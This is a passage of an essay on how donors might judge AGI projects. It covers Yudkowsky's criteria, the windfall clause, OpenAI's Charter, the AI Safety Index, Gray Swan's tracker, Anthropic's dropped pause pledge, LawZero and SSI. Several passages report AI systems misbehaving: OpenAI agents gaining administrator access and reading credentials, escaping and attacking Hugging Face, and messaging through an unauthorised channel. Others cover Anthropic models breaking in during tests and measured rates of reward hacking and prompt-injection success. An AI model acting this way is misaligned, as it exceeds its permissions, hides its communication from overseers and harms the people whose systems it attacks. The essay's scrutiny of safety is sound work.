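| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of alignment | By contract, a group that understands alignment controls the technology | The whole board understands the danger and would let engineers prepare to erase the AI in case the board tried to publish it |
| Research closure | Staff can keep discoveries private at some personal cost | Leaders approve a closed group within the project | Everyone accepts secrecy, and people learn only what they need |
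| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander in | An amateur could not steal the code | Major governments could not steal it unnoticed without unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders say vague things about democracy and sharing | Leaders openly favour a good long-term future for everyone | Leaders aim for what humanity would want on reflection, and put avoiding harm first |
| Alignment mindset | Someone in charge knows that AIs do not automatically obey | The safety group does sound work that isn't obvious | A technical leader can invent deep safety methods and has the authority to use them |
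| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers | It can get a year ahead of most of the field on a chosen goal | It is two years ahead of everyone |

Yudkowsky also described an "excellent" level for command, security and resources, but he feared that trying to reach it would do harm. Military-grade security, for example, would require help from an organisation with military force, and he doubted that anyone could trust that organisation with AGI. He called a single worldwide project "unrealistic" and advised against trying to create one.

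The strict rules on secrecy follow from Yudkowsky's forecast that the first project to build an AGI would need at least another year before it could use the AGI safely for anything important. During that year, anyone who stole a copy could remove the safeguards and run it at full power. He also guessed that leaked ideas would let a careless group build a dangerous AI with a tenth of the work. If a secretive project merged with one that leaked information, the combined project would leak information too.

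He cared about the leaders' values for a related reason. Whoever ran the first safe AGI would have to stop others from building an unsafe one, and so would in effect have a veto over everything people did with AGI.

The leading companies would fail this test today. If open-weight models are only about four months behind, nobody has a two-year lead. OpenAI's security also fell short last summer, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the company's restructuring. It reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's systems and read hundreds of stored credentials.

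Alignment mindset is the hardest requirement for an outsider to assess. Yudkowsky thought that people with ordinary caution could not tell deep safety work from empty statements about safety. He wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, though he did not rule out one led by Paul Christiano. A donor who doubts Yudkowsky's judgement therefore has no way to apply the criterion. The donor can still ask ordinary questions, such as whether the board could publish a model against the engineers' advice, but a project that keeps its research secret, as Yudkowsky wanted, may refuse to answer.

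### Stated goals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that a company could start with a windfall clause, a promise to share with everyone any profit above an enormous amount, such as a trillion dollars a year. Since few companies expect to earn that much, making the promise costs them almost nothing.

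This remains true of the leading companies. OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion in autumn 2026, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, and that would have to grow at least twentyfold before a clause like Bostrom's took effect. A promise with a low expected cost is easier to get from a company, but we learn little about the company from it.

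Almost every leading company claims to follow something like the principle. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promising to benefit humanity. A donor therefore can't use their mission statements to choose among them.

Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) collected more facts about each project. Baum used public sources to record seven attributes:

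- the type of institution
- whether the project published its code
- military connections
- the country or countries where it was based
- its stated goals
- its engagement with safety
- its size

Baum found 45 projects based in 30 countries. Most said they wanted to benefit humanity or advance knowledge, but most were not active on safety. Corporate projects with humanitarian goals tended to be active on it, while academic projects that wanted to advance knowledge tended not to be. Commercial ownership was therefore poor evidence that a project was indifferent to safety. Baum repeated the survey in 2020 with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, and they found 72 active projects in 37 countries.

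The surveys describe projects without grading them, and some of the attributes can count for or against a project. Publishing code lets outsiders inspect it, but Yudkowsky would consider it a failure of closure. The surveys' findings also go out of date. Baum found few military connections in 2017, but several companies that once banned military uses have since reversed those bans, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

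### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. Keeping this promise would mean giving up a lot, but OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

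OpenAI has not withdrawn this promise, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter. The agreement describes the Charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain believes the agreement requires the company to adopt the Charter, but OpenAI could argue that the company only has to publish it.

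OpenAI's more recent statements leave out the promise. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles*, and in June OpenAI (2026) said they guide its work. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not offer to stop competing. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI's November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, argued that developers must continue to compete while they agree on common standards. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm whether it remains committed to the promise and to explain how it would carry it out.

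Even if the promise stands, OpenAI decides when it applies. It can judge that a rival isn't safety-conscious, or that OpenAI itself is closer to AGI. The attorney general could have asked for a precise trigger and an independent party to decide when it has been met, but did not.

The California agreement contains a more practical safeguard. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not investors' interests. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can also halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice.

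The committee's independence is less certain. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, all but two of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Christiano, whom OpenAI appointed in September 2026, and Kolter. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Outsiders also don't know whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The public can verify that the committee can stop a release, but has few details of when and why the committee has done so.

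### The AI Safety Index

Someone comparing companies can use a published rating. The best-known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears twice a year and is meant to make unsafe practices hurt a company's reputation. The newest edition, from July 2026, rates nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

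Seven researchers and governance experts graded the companies, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. They used the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores:

| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |

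Meta came fourth, followed by two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got an A in any domain, and the reviewers thought all nine had inadequate plans for existential safety. Fortune (2025) reported that every company in the previous edition had also received a D or an F for existential safety.

Small differences in the overall grade mean little. A C+ normally starts at 2.3. If the score were a simple average of seven reviewers' grades in six domains, one reviewer could have lifted OpenAI to a C+ by raising one of those 42 grades by a letter.

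A more serious problem is that the reviewers depend on what companies disclose. Within days of the index's publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Agents in OpenAI's systems had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May without the public knowing. At the end of July, Anthropic revealed break-ins by its own models during tests, dating back to April. The reviewers therefore could not have counted these serious failures of control at the two top-ranked companies.

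Relying on disclosure can also lower a company's grade for reasons other than danger. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less evidence of any good practices they might have. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its open-weight approach. This is a fair complaint about measures that assume the developer keeps control of its model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral ignored a survey that the institute says it sent many times.

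The overall grade also combines very different things. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that Anthropic led five of the six domains, but that reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements". A reader who cares mainly about military use, or mainly about extinction, will find the separate judgements more useful. The institute itself campaigns for a pause, although it uses an independent panel to do the grading.

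In late 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which rates how models behave instead of how companies are run. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from two of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. The other measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

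OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to prompt injection. With up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against it 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia. Google's two results came from different models, so a company's rank can depend on which of its models the testers choose.

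These tests would reveal a careless product even if its developer had excellent policies, but not whether the developer was preparing for a much more capable model. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest, because its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. Readers can give its results more weight if someone without ties to OpenAI repeats the tests.

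### The case for a careful frontier company

The best grade in the index went to a company whose founders left OpenAI because they wanted to build AI more carefully. The argument for such a company has four premises: powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful leader can improve the industry's norms, safety researchers need frontier models, and the company will stop when necessary.

If several other companies would build dangerous, powerful AI anyway, one careful person's refusal to join in would not prevent it. But a new competitor can make the others hurry. Suppose the existing companies would build superintelligence with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and a careful newcomer has a one in five chance of building it first, with a 10 percent risk. If the other companies' risk stays the same, the total risk falls to 26 percent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30). If the extra competition raises their risk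 above 35 percent, the newcomer has made catastrophe more likely.

Yudkowsky thought this had already happened once. In 2017, he wrote that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had been trying to build a lead large enough for safety, and that Elon Musk ruined the plan by helping to start OpenAI, which set off an arms race. OpenAI's founders had also presented it as the responsible alternative. Nobody can say how fast AI would have developed without OpenAI or Anthropic, but anyone who founds another careful company has to consider that doing so may lead to another competitor.

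**A careful leader sets norms.** In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year, and California later required large developers to have safety plans. This is reasonable evidence that one company's example can spread, although governments were also asking companies for such policies at the time. More recently, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from OpenAI, names METR and three other organisations as the first evaluators.

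Norms can also get worse. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A company with a good reputation can make such a retreat look respectable, just as it can make a new safeguard look normal.

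**Safety research needs frontier models.** OpenAI said in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. It later added in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Some dangers do appear first in those models, and the people who train a model can study it earlier and more closely than anyone else.

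This shows that safety researchers need access, but embedded evaluators can get it without joining a developer, and much other research needs only open-weight or smaller models. The premise is strongest for research that changes how developers train the largest models, because outsiders usually cannot repeat those training runs.

One test of an AI project is whether the company running it will stop when it must. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities got ahead of the safeguards they required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the old commitments, the company now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe its planned safety work, and Risk Reports,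 which assess the dangers of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. The company also said that no developer could meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable government hackers. In 2001, Yudkowsky made much the same argument against a partial ban.

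Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could increase gradually without any single moment that raised alarm. The newsletter Transformer reported the decision under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". Critics also object that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so having them was no reason to abandon it. A promise to pause is most useful in a close race, and Anthropic's promise no longer covers that case.

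Anthropic could be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good. If so, it can no longer defend its place in the race by saying it will stop when it must. It would have to rely on the other three premises, or on persuading its rivals to stop too, which its leaders are now trying to do.

Anthropic dropped the pledge but still held back some of its training later in 2026. Those decisions are better evidence of caution than any policy document, though they were a much smaller sacrifice than an indefinite halt would be.

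OpenAI's commitments have also become less certain. Its Preparedness Framework still includes a promise to stop further development when a model reaches critical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law, but Not For Private Gain found that it omits this promise. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the narrower framework, so the promise appears only in the document with less legal force.

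Financial interests make it harder to stop an AI project. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Like OpenAI's for-profit arm, it is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' interests with a public purpose. This gives directors some protection if they sacrifice profit for safety, but does not require them to. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

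OpenAI expects to sell shares next year. Its president, Greg Brockman, recently told employees that revenue would be the company's most important business metric, according to Mint. He also told them to resist any pressures that got in the way of the mission. Employees can measure revenue every day, much more easily than they can tell whether they are resisting those pressures enough.

### LawZero and Safe Superintelligence

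Two newer organisations say they have avoided this pressure by putting safety before products. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, started in June 2025 with roughly $30 million from donors, including the Future of Life Institute and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It has no shareholders expecting a profit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that SSI's only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that sales would therefore not distract the company.

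SSI is a company, and it has raised about a hundred times as much as LawZero started with. Investors gave it $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. They may be willing to wait for a return, but they presumably expect one. SSI is therefore still under pressure to build something extremely valuable, even though it doesn't face the pressure to improve a product every few months.

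LawZero has the opposite problem. Its initial funding would not pay for a single $100 million training run, so it may have to show that its design works in smaller models and then persuade a richer organisation to use it. That organisation could adopt the parts that improve performance and leave out the ones that make the system safe.

Outsiders can verify much more about LawZero. Bengio and his colleagues have published the argument for their design, including its weaknesses, and other researchers can check the mathematics. They still can't verify that a large working system would be safe, because LawZero hasn't built one yet.

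By late 2025, SSI had released no product and published almost nothing about its methods. Yudkowsky's list gives a good reason for this, since a company that discovered a shortcut to superintelligence should not advertise it. But outsiders could not tell such a company from one without a good safety plan. The Future of Life Institute's index does not cover SSI, and SSI has no public model for Gray Swan to test.

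SSI's plan may also be changing. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now saw more value in releasing powerful AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. Gradual releases would give outsiders something to examine, but they would also bring back some of the commercial pressure SSI wanted to avoid. Meanwhile, SSI could let evaluators in under a confidentiality agreement and allow them to publish their assessment of its safeguards without revealing how its systems work.
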